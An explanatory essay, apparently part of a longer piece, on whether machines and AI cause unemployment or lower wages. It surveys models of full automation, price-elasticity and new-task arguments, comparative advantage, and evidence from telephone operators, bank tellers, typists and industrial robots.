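The words "who can use it" also matter. In about 2016, Boston Consulting Group estimated that a human welder cost $25 an hour and a robot welder $8, and that the robot might cost $2 within 15 years, according to a newspaper report quoted in a reader's comment on Language Log's *AI panics*. Employers would not have been paying $25 if the robot could have done every welding job.

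The conclusion so far is that pay would be very low. Whether this leads to unemployment depends on other conditions. With no minimum wage and no other income, people might take jobs at $2 an hour, and the unemployment rate could stay low while labour's share of income collapsed. If the law sets a minimum of $10, employers buy machines instead and the clerk is out of work. Benefits or family support worth $5 an hour have a similar effect, because few people will work for less than they can get without working. The unemployment rate doesn't count those who also stop looking for work.

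The cost of living also limits how far wages can fall. Someone working forty hours a week at $2 an hour earns $80, and cannot keep the job if that doesn't cover food, rent and bus fare. Machines also make many goods cheaper, so $80 might buy more, but that helps little if rents don't fall. Leontief called the room for cutting human wages "narrow". In a rich country, most wages are well above what bodily survival requires, and laws, benefits and people's expectations stop them falling long before they reach that level. Abolishing the minimum wage would therefore replace some of the unemployment with very low pay.

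### Models in which machines can do everything

Economists now test the argument on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the tasks people can. Korinek and Suh divide work into tiny tasks and rank them by the computing power a machine needs for each. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of computing power at any given moment, and only people can do the rest. One unit of capital can replace one unit of labour in any task that machines can do. Doing more of one task does little to make up for doing less of another.

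Their equations show how wages can rise for a long time and then fall. Take an invented economy with four units of capital and one of labour, in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks (how easily one can stand in for another) is one half. Let machines take over more of the tasks while everything else stays the same:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
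|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 25% | 1.7 | 1.7 | 97% |
| 50% | 3.2 | 2.6 | 80% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 42% |
| 80% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 100% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |

At first machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable, because output is growing and only people can do them. Later, too many people compete for too few tasks. Once machines can do 80 per cent of tasks, a worker earns only what a unit of capital earns, so wages can collapse before machines can do everything.

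The table keeps the amount of capital fixed. With nine units instead of four, the collapse would come at 90 per cent, because labour would stay scarce for longer. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and the building of new capital. Wages can rise for ever if human tasks have no upper limit of complexity and enough hard ones always remain. If there is a limit, as the finite capacity of the brain suggests, machines reach it and wages collapse however much people save. In their simulations of full automation within 20 years and within five, wages collapsed while output grew far faster than in the past. In a simulated burst of automation that left many hard tasks, wages fell and then recovered. They also found that society could keep wages growing by reserving enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges.

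Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that people will learn how to do every kind of work using a finite amount of computing power, and that the total supply of computing power will grow without limit. He counts robots and their energy as part of that supply. He calls work "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with producing energy or food, and "supplementary" if it can, as with hospitality or literature. On these assumptions, computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. He argues that comparative advantage doesn't reserve any of it for people, because growth needs ever more of every bottleneck task and the supply of human labour is fixed.

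A worker in bottleneck work then earns exactly the capped wage, *A* × *C*, where *C* is the computing power needed to replace the worker in the hardest task that worker can do, and *A* is the output that one unit of computing power yields. Pay stays above zero because each worker frees computing power for other uses. But pay stops growing while output keeps growing, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

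Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all computers might one day perform 10^54, which would make all the brains on earth a negligible part of the total. But on the same figures, the world's computers now perform only about 10^21, while eight billion brains perform roughly 10^26 to 10^28. Computing power would have to double at least sixteen times to match them, so the long run he describes could be decades away even if AGI already existed.

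Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo's argument that much of today's work "may never be automated" because it is not essential to growth. In his model, however, people keep such work because so many of them are available for it that their pay is lower than the cost of the computers that could replace them.

Restrepo also concludes that average wages would be higher than before AGI. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, object that he compares complete automation with none, whereas workers today would start from partial automation. In the invented economy, for example, workers earn as much under full automation as they did without machines, but less than half of what they earned when machines did 50 per cent of the tasks.

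Thompson and colleagues also doubt the assumptions. They argue that nobody would pay to watch a machine do an athlete's job, because spectators value human struggle, and that rare minerals might limit growth however much computing power there is. Cost could delay automation long after it becomes possible. They cite an estimate that people will remain cheaper for decades at many tasks computer vision can already do, even if the cost of automation halves every year. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes a different assumption. Handling objects is harder for machines than it looks, as Michie noted in 1973. If automating essential physical tasks takes a large enough amount of computing power, people will keep doing them for a long time and labour will keep a share of income, but they will do so permanently only if computing power stops growing or no amount of it would be enough.

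### Earlier machines and the limits of the horse comparison

Machines did cap the pay for particular tasks in the past, as in Wiener's example of the steam shovel. The wider argument failed because it rested on the premise that machines could do every task, old and new. The steam shovel needed a driver, and a man who had dug by hand could learn to drive it or work in a shop. Language Log points out that Wiener badly underestimated how hard it would be to build machines that recognise patterns, control complicated robots or understand speech. The telephone created the new job of operator, which machines could not do at first, and only people did it for decades before automatic switchboards took over most of the work.

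Michael (1962), in *Cybernation*, had expected this obstacle to disappear soon. He thought automation might differ in kind from earlier machinery, and that within two decades machines would think as well as most middle-level staff. He was wrong about the date but could still be right about the principle. If AI can do new tasks as readily as old ones, the growth of employment after earlier inventions is weak evidence about how AI will affect employment. Leontief himself thought machines could replace every human faculty except creative imagination, though he added that the market rewards it in only a few outstanding people.

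The horse comparison is weaker than the wage-cap argument and adds little to it. Horses provided one main service, pulling and carrying, and could not retrain when engines did it better. Their numbers fell because owners stopped breeding and feeding them, so the 86 per cent is a fall in population rather than an unemployment rate. Workers displaced by machines remain in the population and still need an income.

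Unlike horses, people can also own property and buy goods. Someone with enough shares in the firms that use the machines could lose a job and still live well. But this protects incomes only where ownership is widespread, and many workers have little besides their pay. People's spending also gives limited protection. When people buy more, firms hire more workers only if some of the production still needs them, and under full automation none of it does.

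Leontief thought the greatest difference between workers and horses was the vote. "Human beings are not horses", he wrote in 1979, because they can reason and vote. Four years later he joked that if horses had been able to join a political party, Congress might have put 20 million of them out to pasture and charged it to the defence budget. Voters can demand shorter hours, public incomes or jobs reserved for people, even if machines could do the work. But Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI firms might become rich enough to gain overwhelming political power, and workers would then have to win those votes against the owners.

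## The view that economies replace the work machines take

Many economists have thought that Wiener and Leontief described only part of what happens. A machine that saves labour also saves money, and whoever gets that money spends it on something else, which people may be needed to make. On this view, machines move workers from one kind of work to another, sometimes painfully, but don't leave a growing number of them without work.

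### Yale Brozen and the lump of labour

Yale Brozen, an economist at the University of Chicago's business school, made the case in a lecture at Wabash College, Indiana, on 12 May 1965, while the National Commission was still at work. Chicago Booth's *Don’t Fear Automation…Fear the Minimum Wage* is an edited version. Brozen traced much of the alarm to the assumption that buyers want a fixed amount of goods. On that assumption, if an automatic machine lets a man make twice as many widgets an hour, half the hours of work disappear. Brozen accused the US president of reasoning this way when the president said that machines replaced about 1.8 million jobholders a year. The accusation was unfair, because the president's figure is a gross loss and doesn't show how much work remains.

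The British economist David Schloss had named this mistake "the theory of the Lump of Labour" in 1891.

Brozen's best evidence against the fear that machines eliminate jobs covered 1919 to 1962, when the hours of labour needed per unit of American output fell by 67 per cent. The number of jobs grew from 42 million to 68 million over that period, whereas it would have fallen to about 14 million if output had stayed fixed. He also cited a Department of Labor study of 17 large offices that had installed computers. Their total staff grew by an average of 7 per cent between 1953 and 1957, although it fell in four of them.

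These figures show that the amount of work is not fixed. Brozen went further and claimed that automation had not added to unemployment at all. That is harder to show, because it requires a guess about what the same economy would have been like without the machines. He guessed that if wages had risen more slowly over the previous decade, automation would have raised the number of jobs to 91 million instead of 71 million. But by his own figures only a little over 3 million Americans were unemployed, so there was nobody to fill most of the extra 20 million jobs.

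Brozen blamed the unemployment of teenagers and unskilled workers on the minimum wage, which had risen from 29 per cent of average factory pay in 1949 to 51 per cent in 1963. But most of that rise came at once, when the minimum went from 40 to 75 cents in January 1950, so the rise is a weak explanation for unemployment that grew later in the decade. He agreed with the pessimists that employers won't hire someone whose work is worth less than the legal minimum. Unlike Leontief, he expected machines to raise the value of an hour of unskilled work, so he wanted more of them.

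People who accuse pessimists of the lump-of-labour fallacy usually reason that higher productivity makes people richer, and richer people always want more. But Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* that people can want more goods without those goods requiring more workers. The demand for labour keeps pace with output only if labour's share of income holds steady, and in the United States that share has fallen by about six percentage points, or a tenth, since the early 2000s. Pessimists can therefore expect machines to take over more and more tasks without believing that the amount of work is fixed, and optimists have to explain what brings people back into production.

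### Lower prices

One answer is that machines make products cheaper, so people buy more of them. Whether this saves jobs in the industry using the machines depends on the price elasticity of demand. The derivation below follows Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, and assumes a constant elasticity for simplicity. Let *L* be the number of workers, *A* output per worker, *w* the wage, *p* the price and *e* the elasticity.

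1. Output is *A* × *L*.
2. If labour is the only cost and firms compete, the price equals the labour cost of one unit, so *p* = *w* / *A*.
3. Buyers want a quantity *k* × *p*^(−*e*), where *k* is a constant that reflects the size of the market.
4. Firms make what buyers want, so *L* = *k* × *p*^(−*e*) / *A*. Putting in the price gives *L* = *k* × *w*^(−*e*) × *A*^(*e* − 1).

With the wage unchanged, employment therefore varies as *A*^(*e* − 1). It grows with productivity if the elasticity is above one and shrinks if it is below one. When productivity doubles and the price halves, the results are:

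| Elasticity | Change in sales | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −50% |
| 0.5 | +41% | −29% |
| 1 | +100% | none |
| 1.5 | +183% | +41% |
| 2 | +300% | +100% |

The top row shows the lump of labour case, in which buyers want the same quantity at any price. Ricardo's stocking makers could make four times as many stockings but sell only twice as many, so half of them would have lost their jobs. If prices fell in proportion to the rise in output per worker, the elasticity of demand was 0.5.

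Prices often fall by less than the formula assumes. If materials make up half the cost, doubling productivity lowers the price by only a quarter. Even at an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise by 54 per cent and the industry's employment falls by 23 per cent. The firms that supply the materials, however, have 54 per cent more to produce. A company without competitors may also keep its price the same and take the savings as profit.

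The elasticity also changes over time. In *Automation and jobs*, a shorter account of his research, Bessen writes that the average adult in the early nineteenth century had one set of clothes. When cloth became cheaper, people bought much more of it. By the middle of the twentieth century, people had full closets and were using cloth for curtains and upholstery, so further price cuts did little to raise sales.

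Bessen models this by ranking the uses of a product by what each is worth to the buyer, who pays for every use worth more than the price. Suppose the possible uses of cloth are spread evenly in value between nothing and $10 a yard. At $8 people buy cloth for a fifth of the uses, and the elasticity is 4. At $5 they buy it for half, and the elasticity is 1. At $2 they buy it for four-fifths, and the elasticity is 0.25. If the wage stays the same, employment is proportional to the price times the quantity sold, so it rises by 56 per cent as the price falls from $8 to $5, then returns to its original level as the price falls to $2. Bessen proves that several other common distributions also give an elasticity above one at high prices and below one at low prices.

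His estimates for three American industries fit this pattern:

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but people consumed a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so the mills needed more workers. The number of production workers in American mills that wove cotton and synthetic cloth later fell from more than 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, and the number in steel fell from more than 500,000 to 100,000. Imports account for part of the decline, especially in steel after 1982 and textiles after 1995.

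Bessen calls the elasticities very rough. He also chose three industries that at some point became large employers, and an industry whose market was saturated early would look different. But his history is still evidence against the idea that fast automation is what destroys jobs, because productivity in textiles and steel grew about as quickly while employment was rising as while it was falling. Demand determines whether employment rises or falls, and faster progress only speeds up the change. Knowing what a machine can do is therefore not enough to predict whether an industry will add or cut jobs.

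All of this assumes that each unit still takes some human labour. When a machine does the whole job, higher sales do not restore employment. Bessen found that of 271 occupations in the 1950 census, only lift operator had disappeared by 2010 mainly because of automation. Most of the others still existed in some form. Some had gone because people stopped wanting the service, as with boarding-house keepers, or because newer technology made it obsolete, as with telegraph operators. Telephone operators' work came close to full automation between 1920 and 1940. Autor and colleagues cite research showing that local operators' employment fell by 50 to 80 per cent within a decade after AT&T installed mechanical switching in a city.

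### Spending and investment elsewhere

An industry can lose workers while total employment stays the same. Suppose 1,000 shirt makers each earn $100 a day in an industry with no other costs, so customers spend $100,000 a day on shirts. If productivity doubles and the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, 707 shirt makers remain and customers spend $70,700. Customers have $29,300 left over, which is what the 293 dismissed workers used to earn. If they spend it on haircuts, and barbers also earn $100 a day and have no other costs, there is work for 293 more barbers.

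The same arithmetic applies when the industry gains jobs. At an elasticity of 1.5, it hires 414 more shirt makers, but customers pay for them with $41,400 that they used to spend on other things. In this simple economy, the elasticity determines how jobs are divided among industries, while the total number of jobs depends on total spending, as the National Commission argued in 1966.

Farming is the largest example. Brozen, quoted in Time's *The Cybernated Generation*, said that half the population had farmed seventy years earlier and only 7 per cent still did. "Society uses whatever number of people it has", he concluded. In his lecture he said that some of the former farm workers had moved into education, medicine, recreation and similar services, which had employed two or three workers in every hundred a century earlier and five times that share by 1965.

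But customers may spend their $29,300 on something that machines make, in which case much of the money goes to the machines' owners. They may also buy imports, or save the money when firms don't want to borrow it. In each case fewer than 293 people find work. People can also take part of the gain as free time. An essay that the Cato Institute published in the 1980s argued that any long-run unemployment from technology would "certainly not be involuntary" and would come as shorter working days and weeks and fewer earners per family. Working hours fell for much of the industrial era, but total hours worked don't distinguish a family that gives up a second wage because it can afford to from one that can't find a second job.

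If shirt companies keep their prices up, the savings from machines become profit, which shareholders may use to build factories or buy more machines, employing builders and engineers. Jobs making the machines cannot replace all the lost work, because a machine that cost as much in wages as it saved would not be worth buying. The remaining jobs have to come from other investment or from spending. Ricardo had shown that workers can suffer in the meantime if a capitalist buys the machine with money that would have paid wages.

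Hötte, Somers and Theodorakopoulos (2022), in *Technology and jobs*, reviewed 127 studies of industrialised economies published between 1988 and 2021. More of the studies supported the mechanisms that create work than supported displacement, and the reviewers concluded that job creation has typically more than offset the jobs lost. However, they counted studies rather than jobs, and they counted a study as support for the income mechanism if it found any one step in that mechanism, such as higher productivity or lower prices, even if it did not trace the effect to new jobs. Among the studies that measured technology by productivity, the net effects on employment were more often negative than positive. The reviewers avoided claiming that technology has a net positive effect.

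### New tasks

Lower prices and higher spending help workers only while people still do part of the work. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) treat production as a range of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. Total wages equal labour's share of income multiplied by total output, and technology can change both.

Suppose an economy produces $100 a day through a hundred equally valuable tasks, and people do 60 of them and earn $60. If machines take over six of those tasks, labour's share of output falls from 60 to 54 per cent, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. Production also becomes cheaper, so output grows, which is the productivity effect. If output grows by 2 per cent, total wages come to about $55. Output would have to grow by 11 per cent to bring them back to $60. The reinstatement effect occurs when new tasks appear that people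 do better or more cheaply than machines. If these tasks restore labour's share to 60 per cent, with output still up 2 per cent, wages rise to $61.20.

A machine that is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces can therefore be worse for workers than one that is much cheaper. It displaces just as many people but adds little to output, so workers lose the tasks and get almost none of the extra spending that larger savings would create.

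Acemoglu and Restrepo used data on American industries to estimate the size of each effect. They attributed the slower growth of employment in the three decades before their article to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, and to weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. Their evidence suggests that compensation for lost work varies from one period to another and had recently weakened. But they inferred the new tasks from shifts in labour's share and in the mix of occupations, and did not observe them directly.

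Autor, Chin and colleagues used job titles to identify new kinds of work in *New Frontiers* (2024). The US Census Bureau asks people to describe their jobs in their own words, and its coders classify the answers using an index of roughly 30,000 titles. When several people give a title that doesn't fit, managers decide whether to add it. The index gained "airplane designer" in 1950, "mental-health counselor" in 1970 and "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000. Autor and his colleagues compared successive editions from 1930 to 2018 and removed titles that only reworded old ones. "Software applications developer" did not count as new because "software developer" was already listed.

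"New Frontiers: The Origins and Content of New Work, 1940–2018" estimated that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had jobs with titles added since 1940. The share was 74 per cent among professionals and 46 per cent in factory production. The Census Bureau doesn't publish the number of people in each title, so the paper assumed that workers are spread evenly across the titles in an occupation. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles were new, the paper counted 5 per cent of its workers as doing new work.

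This assumption probably makes the figure too high. For their 2026 paper, Autor and colleagues obtained confidential written answers to census surveys from 2011 to 2023 and matched each one to the index. They found that 18.3 per cent of workers were in jobs introduced since 1970, whereas the older method gives about one in three. The direct count errs low because it treats doubtful matches as old work, but the gap is too large to ignore. A new title also does not always describe a new activity. "Sommelier" entered the index in 2010 because enough people by then gave it as their job, but restaurants had long employed people to choose wine.

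Even so, the titles show where work has been growing. Between 1940 and 1980, new jobs appeared in much the same occupations as existing ones, including many middle-wage jobs in factories and offices. After 1980, they appeared mostly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. Workers with degrees moved into the new professional jobs. For workers with no more than a high school education, growth in low-paid personal and health services replaced most of the growth lost in middle-wage jobs.

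The 2024 study also examined which inventions create new work. It compared the text of American patents since 1920 with descriptions of workers' tasks and with the titles that describe what workers produce. A patent that resembled the task descriptions, such as one for an automatic mail sorter, counted as automation. One that resembled the titles, such as one for a method of strengthening fingernails, counted as augmentation, meaning that it could make the product better or more varied. New titles appeared where augmentation was frequent. Automation did not produce new titles, and it reduced employment in the occupations it affected. This effect on employment seems to have grown stronger since 1980, with no matching gain from augmentation, but the measures are too coarse to be sure.

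These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that an economy automatically replaces the work machines take. New jobs appeared in large numbers, but they came from other inventions and from changes in what people wanted to buy. In the task model, the two kinds of invention need not advance at the same rate. Nothing guarantees that new tasks will go to people, either, and Korinek and Suh argue that a sufficiently general machine could do them from the start. An index of human occupations would not record such tasks. Autor and his colleagues acknowledge that automation may well create new tasks for machines and that they cannot measure these tasks.

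In the recent survey data, people in new kinds of work earned about 2 per cent more than similar people in the same occupation, industry and county. The advantage was nearly 5 per cent for titles added between 2000 and 2018, and had disappeared for those from the 1970s. Autor and colleagues attribute it to the scarcity of the necessary skills when the work is new. If machines could learn a new job as soon as it existed, those skills would never be scarce, and workers might lose the extra pay.

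### Comparative advantage

Another argument applies even if machines are better than people at everything. David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, devised for trade between countries, holds that two parties both gain if each specialises in what it gives up least to produce. The economics writer Noah Smith applies it to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2026), an essay he first published two years earlier and reposted with a clarifying introduction. The table uses his figures for the value of an hour's work, plus an invented $50 for a doctor who tries engineering.

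| | Medicine | Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Person | $200 | $50 |

The machine is five times as good as the person at medicine and forty times as good at engineering. But it gives up two dollars of engineering for each dollar of medicine it produces, while the person gives up only 25 cents. If the machine does the engineering and the person sees the patients, they produce $2,200 an hour between them, compared with $1,050 if they swap. The machine can do a human doctor's hour of work in a fifth of an hour, but as long as it can earn $2,000 an hour in engineering, that time costs $400. The human doctor keeps the job because the work is worth only $200.

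The doctor's pay depends on machines remaining scarce. Suppose companies build so many that one more hour of engineering is worth only $100. The machines spread into medicine, and replacing an hour of a human doctor's work now costs $20. She still has a comparative advantage in medicine and gains by specialising in it, since she could earn no more than $2.50 an hour as an engineer. But $20 an hour may not pay the rent. Barnett (2025) argues more generally, in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, that anyone who will accept a low enough wage can have a job, so comparative advantage is compatible with pay that doesn't cover a person's food.

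Smith replies that abundance makes society richer, and that a richer society bids up the price of the machines' best uses. In the example, engineering would stay near $2,000 an hour however many machines there were. That could happen, but comparative advantage does not imply it. The price stays high only if demand for what machines do best grows as fast as the supply of machines.

Barnett doubts that innovation can keep wages from falling for ever, because some resources are fixed. Suppose land accounts for a tenth of the value of production, and the economy gets ten times as many workers (counting machines as workers) and ten times as much capital on the same land. Wages then fall by 21 per cent under the standard formula he uses, and technology would have to become 26 per cent more productive to prevent this. He thinks innovation might offset this pressure for many years but must eventually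 slow. He guesses that there is a one in three chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a hundred.

Smith says only that plentiful, well-paid work is possible if AI faces a limit that people do not. A shortage of computing power would be such a limit, but a shortage of energy or land would not, because people need those too and the owners of the machines could outbid them. He compares this to horses, which lost the competition for city land and for their owners' time. He therefore wants laws to stop data centres from using too much of the energy and land that people need.

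## The view that the harm falls on particular workers

In the shirt example, customers' savings paid for 293 new barbers, exactly as many as the shirt makers who lost their jobs. But the new barbers may not be the former shirt makers. The barbershops may hire school leavers or open in another town, and even a fifty-year-old shirt maker who retrains starts again as a beginner. Some writers on machines and work accept that machines don't reduce the total amount of work, but worry about the workers they displace. They think these workers can lose income for years, and that laws, unions and employers largely decide who gets the gains.

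MIT Sloan Management Review's *Learning From Automation Anxiety of the Past* illustrates this view with two examples. In Britain, output per worker grew by 46 per cent between 1770 and 1840, but real wages stagnated or fell for people in the lower ranks as machines and child workers replaced adult craftsmen. Someone who started work in 1770 could have died of old age without seeing any of the gains. Machines were not the only cause, since wars and a growing population also held wages down in those years. The other example is the lamplighters of New York, who went on strike on 24 April 1907 and left most of Manhattan dark. Electric light benefited the city but not the lamplighters, whose trade of almost 500 years it was about to end.

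### Telephone operators

Before dial telephones, an operator connected every local call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1920, about 2 per cent of all working women in the United States did this job, as did 4 per cent of young, white, American-born working women. AT&T, which ran most of the network, then began to install mechanical switches that connected calls using electrical pulses from the caller's dial. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, but the changeover itself, known as a cutover, took a few minutes.

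Cities switched to dial service at different times, sometimes for no obvious reason. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got it in December 1924, and Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, in March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these differences to separate the effect of dial service from other changes in women's work. They dated the cutovers from company archives and some 26,000 newspaper pages, and matched them to complete census records from 1910 to 1940. Their main comparison covers 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had a cutover by 1940. The 50 to 80 per cent fall in operators' jobs mentioned earlier comes from this comparison, and was an immediate fall among women aged 16 to 25.

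To learn what became of the women already at the switchboards, Feigenbaum and Gross had to find them in the next census, which was difficult because most of them changed their names when they married. They used FamilySearch, a genealogy site where people attach old records to their ancestors, to follow about 27,000 operators for ten years, and compared each with similar working women from her own neighbourhood. The table gives the effect of a cutover ten years later, with a range where their two methods differ.

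| Age at the first census | Chance of still being an operator | Chance of having any job |
|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | down 5 points | down 3 to 4 points |
| 21–25 | down 7 to 8 points | down about 3 points |
| 26 and over | down 12 to 14 points | down 7 to 8 points |

The loss of employment is clear by both methods only for the oldest group. The figures look small because many operators would have left anyway, usually to raise a family. For the women who wanted to stay, this was one of the few jobs open to them that could become a career. Former operators who were still working had moved into occupations that paid about 5 per cent less than the occupations of operators in cities without dial. That comparison uses the typical pay of each occupation, so it misses any woman who earned less in the same occupation.

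The Women's Bureau of the Department of Labor surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities at the time. A year later, the telephone company had taken back 18 of them, and another 33 had found work elsewhere, in shops, offices, factories and on private switchboards. The other 27, more than a third, were in neither group. Many of the women had been unemployed for a time and then accepted lower wages.

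Girls who reached working age after a cutover did better. Dial service eliminated operator jobs equal in number to about 0.7 per cent of a city's young women, yet the share of young women with a job did not measurably change. The margin of error is about 0.8 of a percentage point either way, so the employment figure alone can't rule out that nothing replaced the lost jobs. People often cite the result as proof that the next generation lost nothing, which slightly overstates it.

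The jobs that young women took instead are better evidence. Among those with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in typing and secretarial work rose by 0.5 points and the share in restaurants by 0.8. If the women had simply spread across the existing occupations, the share in typing and secretarial work would have risen by only about 0.2 points and the share in restaurants by about 0.06. Women in their early twenties often became secretaries at similar pay, while teenagers more often became waitresses and earned less. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that wages fell in the occupations that took the women in, although their wage data are too limited to rule out a change of 10 per cent.

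Most of the extra secretarial jobs appeared in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Savings on telephone calls do not explain these jobs, because AT&T's companies usually raised their charges after a cutover and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone per year. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that some doctors and lawyers had long wanted a stenographer but could not compete with the telephone company for young women. These new jobs are about the most direct evidence anyone has of new tasks replacing old ones. But the replacement depended on local conditions. Employment of young women did fall after a cutover in the cities where the Depression hit hardest, and results were also worse in manufacturing cities, where most employers wanted men.

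### Bank tellers and typists

Economists often cite bank tellers as workers whose jobs survived automation. American banks installed cash machines in large numbers from the 1970s. According to Bessen, a branch in the average urban market needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Branches had become cheaper to run, and new laws made it easier for banks to open them, so the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. On these figures, the total number of tellers needed would have fallen by only about 7 per cent, even though each branch needed 35 per cent fewer. The tellers who remained spent less time counting notes and more time selling loans and accounts.

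The story usually ends there, but the number of tellers later fell, from about 600,000 in 2008 to about 350,000 in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Cash machines had made branches cheaper to run, which gave banks a reason to open more of them. Banking by telephone and computer then removed customers' reason to visit, and banks closed branches. A conclusion drawn in 2004 about the effect of computers on tellers would have held for only a few more years.

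Typing followed a similar course. The office jobs that absorbed would-be operators in the 1920s and 1930s were themselves threatened once managers had word processors and could type their own letters. American employers had about 240,000 typists and word-processing operators in 2002, and about 40,000 twenty years later. Some of this decline is relabelling, because a typist whose job title changes to administrative assistant leaves the count without losing her job. The number of secretaries has fallen much less. More than three million Americans still do secretarial and administrative work, much of it arranging meetings, dealing with callers and knowing whom to ask.

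### Robots in the United States and Germany

An industrial robot is a programmable arm that welds, paints or moves parts, mostly in car and electronics plants. Acemoglu and Restrepo, whose task model the previous section described, measured what happened to American jobs where robots arrived between 1990 and 2007. They compared 722 commuting zones, areas within which people travel to work. A factory might buy robots because local business is booming, which would hide job losses. To avoid this problem, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted how many robots each zone would have from its mix of industries and how quickly the same industries were installing robots in Europe.

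They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the national employment-to-population ratio by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. In a country with 100 million adults, 60 million of them working, that would mean 60,000 robots and 200,000 fewer jobs, or a little over three jobs per robot. Their comparison of places shows only how much worse a city with many robots, such as Detroit, did than a city with few. To get a national figure, they had to model the benefits that other places receive, such as cheaper cars, so the figure depends on the accuracy of that model.

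Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues applied a similar method to Germany from 1994 to 2014 and found a different result. Germany had far more robots per worker, and they eliminated manufacturing jobs, but business services in the same areas added about as many, so total local employment did not fall. Manufacturing workers who already had jobs mostly kept them, often by changing occupation within the same plant. Employers reduced their factory workforces by hiring fewer young people.

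German unions and works councils, which give employees a say in how a plant is run, have often accepted limits on pay in exchange for job security, which could explain why existing workers stayed. German factories also exported a great deal in those years, and some of them made the robots. Because the two countries differ in so many ways, comparing them can't show which of these factors mattered.

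In the wider literature, Germany looks more typical than the United States. Hötte and colleagues found that studies of robots generally report enough new work to offset the losses, probably in making and maintaining the machines. But low-skilled, production and manufacturing workers lost out in the studies they reviewed, and computers mostly favoured skilled people and service jobs. Displaced workers gain little from the new jobs unless someone trains them, as a welder would need training to become a robot technician.

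### What losing a job costs

Estimates of the cost to an individual come mainly from research on mass layoffs. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan published the best-known study in 1993. They used Pennsylvania's administrative records to follow workers who had spent at least six years with one employer and then left when the firm was in trouble. Several years later they were still earning about 25 per cent less than similar workers who had kept their jobs. Most had found work again, but their new employers did not pay them for their seniority at the old firm or their knowledge of its methods.

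Losing a job does more harm when the economy is weak. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter calculated in 2011 that American men who lost a job in a mass layoff when unemployment was below 6 per cent lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings over the following two decades. The loss was 2.8 years of earnings if unemployment was above 8 per cent. This fits the experience of the operators in Depression cities and supports the National Commission's view that total spending determines much of the harm.

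Most of those layoffs had nothing to do with machines. Firms that close are usually losing customers, while firms that automate are often growing and can move people to other duties. Bessen and three colleagues followed workers at Dutch companies that had invested unusually large sums in automation. On average these workers lost roughly a tenth of one year's pay over five years, far less than the Pennsylvanians. That average includes many people who lost nothing, so those who had to leave lost considerably more.

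A country can gain overall despite losses like these. Suppose a machine saves each of a million customers $1 a year and costs fifty workers $10,000 a year each. The customers gain a million dollars and the workers lose half a million, so the customers could compensate the workers in full and still come out ahead. But the market doesn't require them to, and a customer who saves a dollar will hardly notice. The Old Weaver thought the few had no right to complain. People who hold this view would reply that everyone else gets cheaper cloth at the expense of those few.

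### The decline of routine jobs

The same pattern appears in whole classes of occupation. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers replace people mainly in routine tasks, those that a programmer can write down as explicit rules. Calculating a payroll and repeating the same movement on an assembly line are both routine. Persuading a jury isn't, and nor is cleaning a hotel room, because guests leave each room in a different state. Many routine jobs were in the middle of the pay scale, in offices and factories. The work that computers could not do was at both ends, in the professions and in low-paid services.

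Autor later calculated that sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs made up 60 per cent of American employment in 1979 and 46 per cent in 2012. Economists call this decline in the share of middle jobs polarisation. It changes the mix of jobs and can happen without any rise in unemployment. If an economy grows from 100 jobs to 140 while the share of middle jobs falls from 60 to 46 per cent, the number of middle jobs rises from 60 to 64 and the number of other jobs rises from 40 to 76.

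Prospects did change for people without a degree. The census job titles showed that new work for them shifted towards low-paid services. The unemployment rate does not show this shift, because care workers and machine operators both count as employed. Wiener and *The Triple Revolution* predicted that people would run out of jobs, which these figures do not show. But the workers they were most concerned about, the clerks and machine operators, did lose ground. Trade with China and other low-wage countries also removed factory jobs in this period, so computers are only part of the explanation.

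### Bargaining power or machines

In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (2024), Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer blame employers' power rather than machines. They work for the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington research group with close ties to trade unions. They argue that most workers' wages have grown slowly in recent decades because policymakers deliberately weakened unions and let inflation erode the federal minimum wage, which has been $7.25 an hour since 2009. They say technology had little to do with it, and that talk of AI distracts from the real causes. They conclude that the best AI policy for workers is to strengthen workers' bargaining position.

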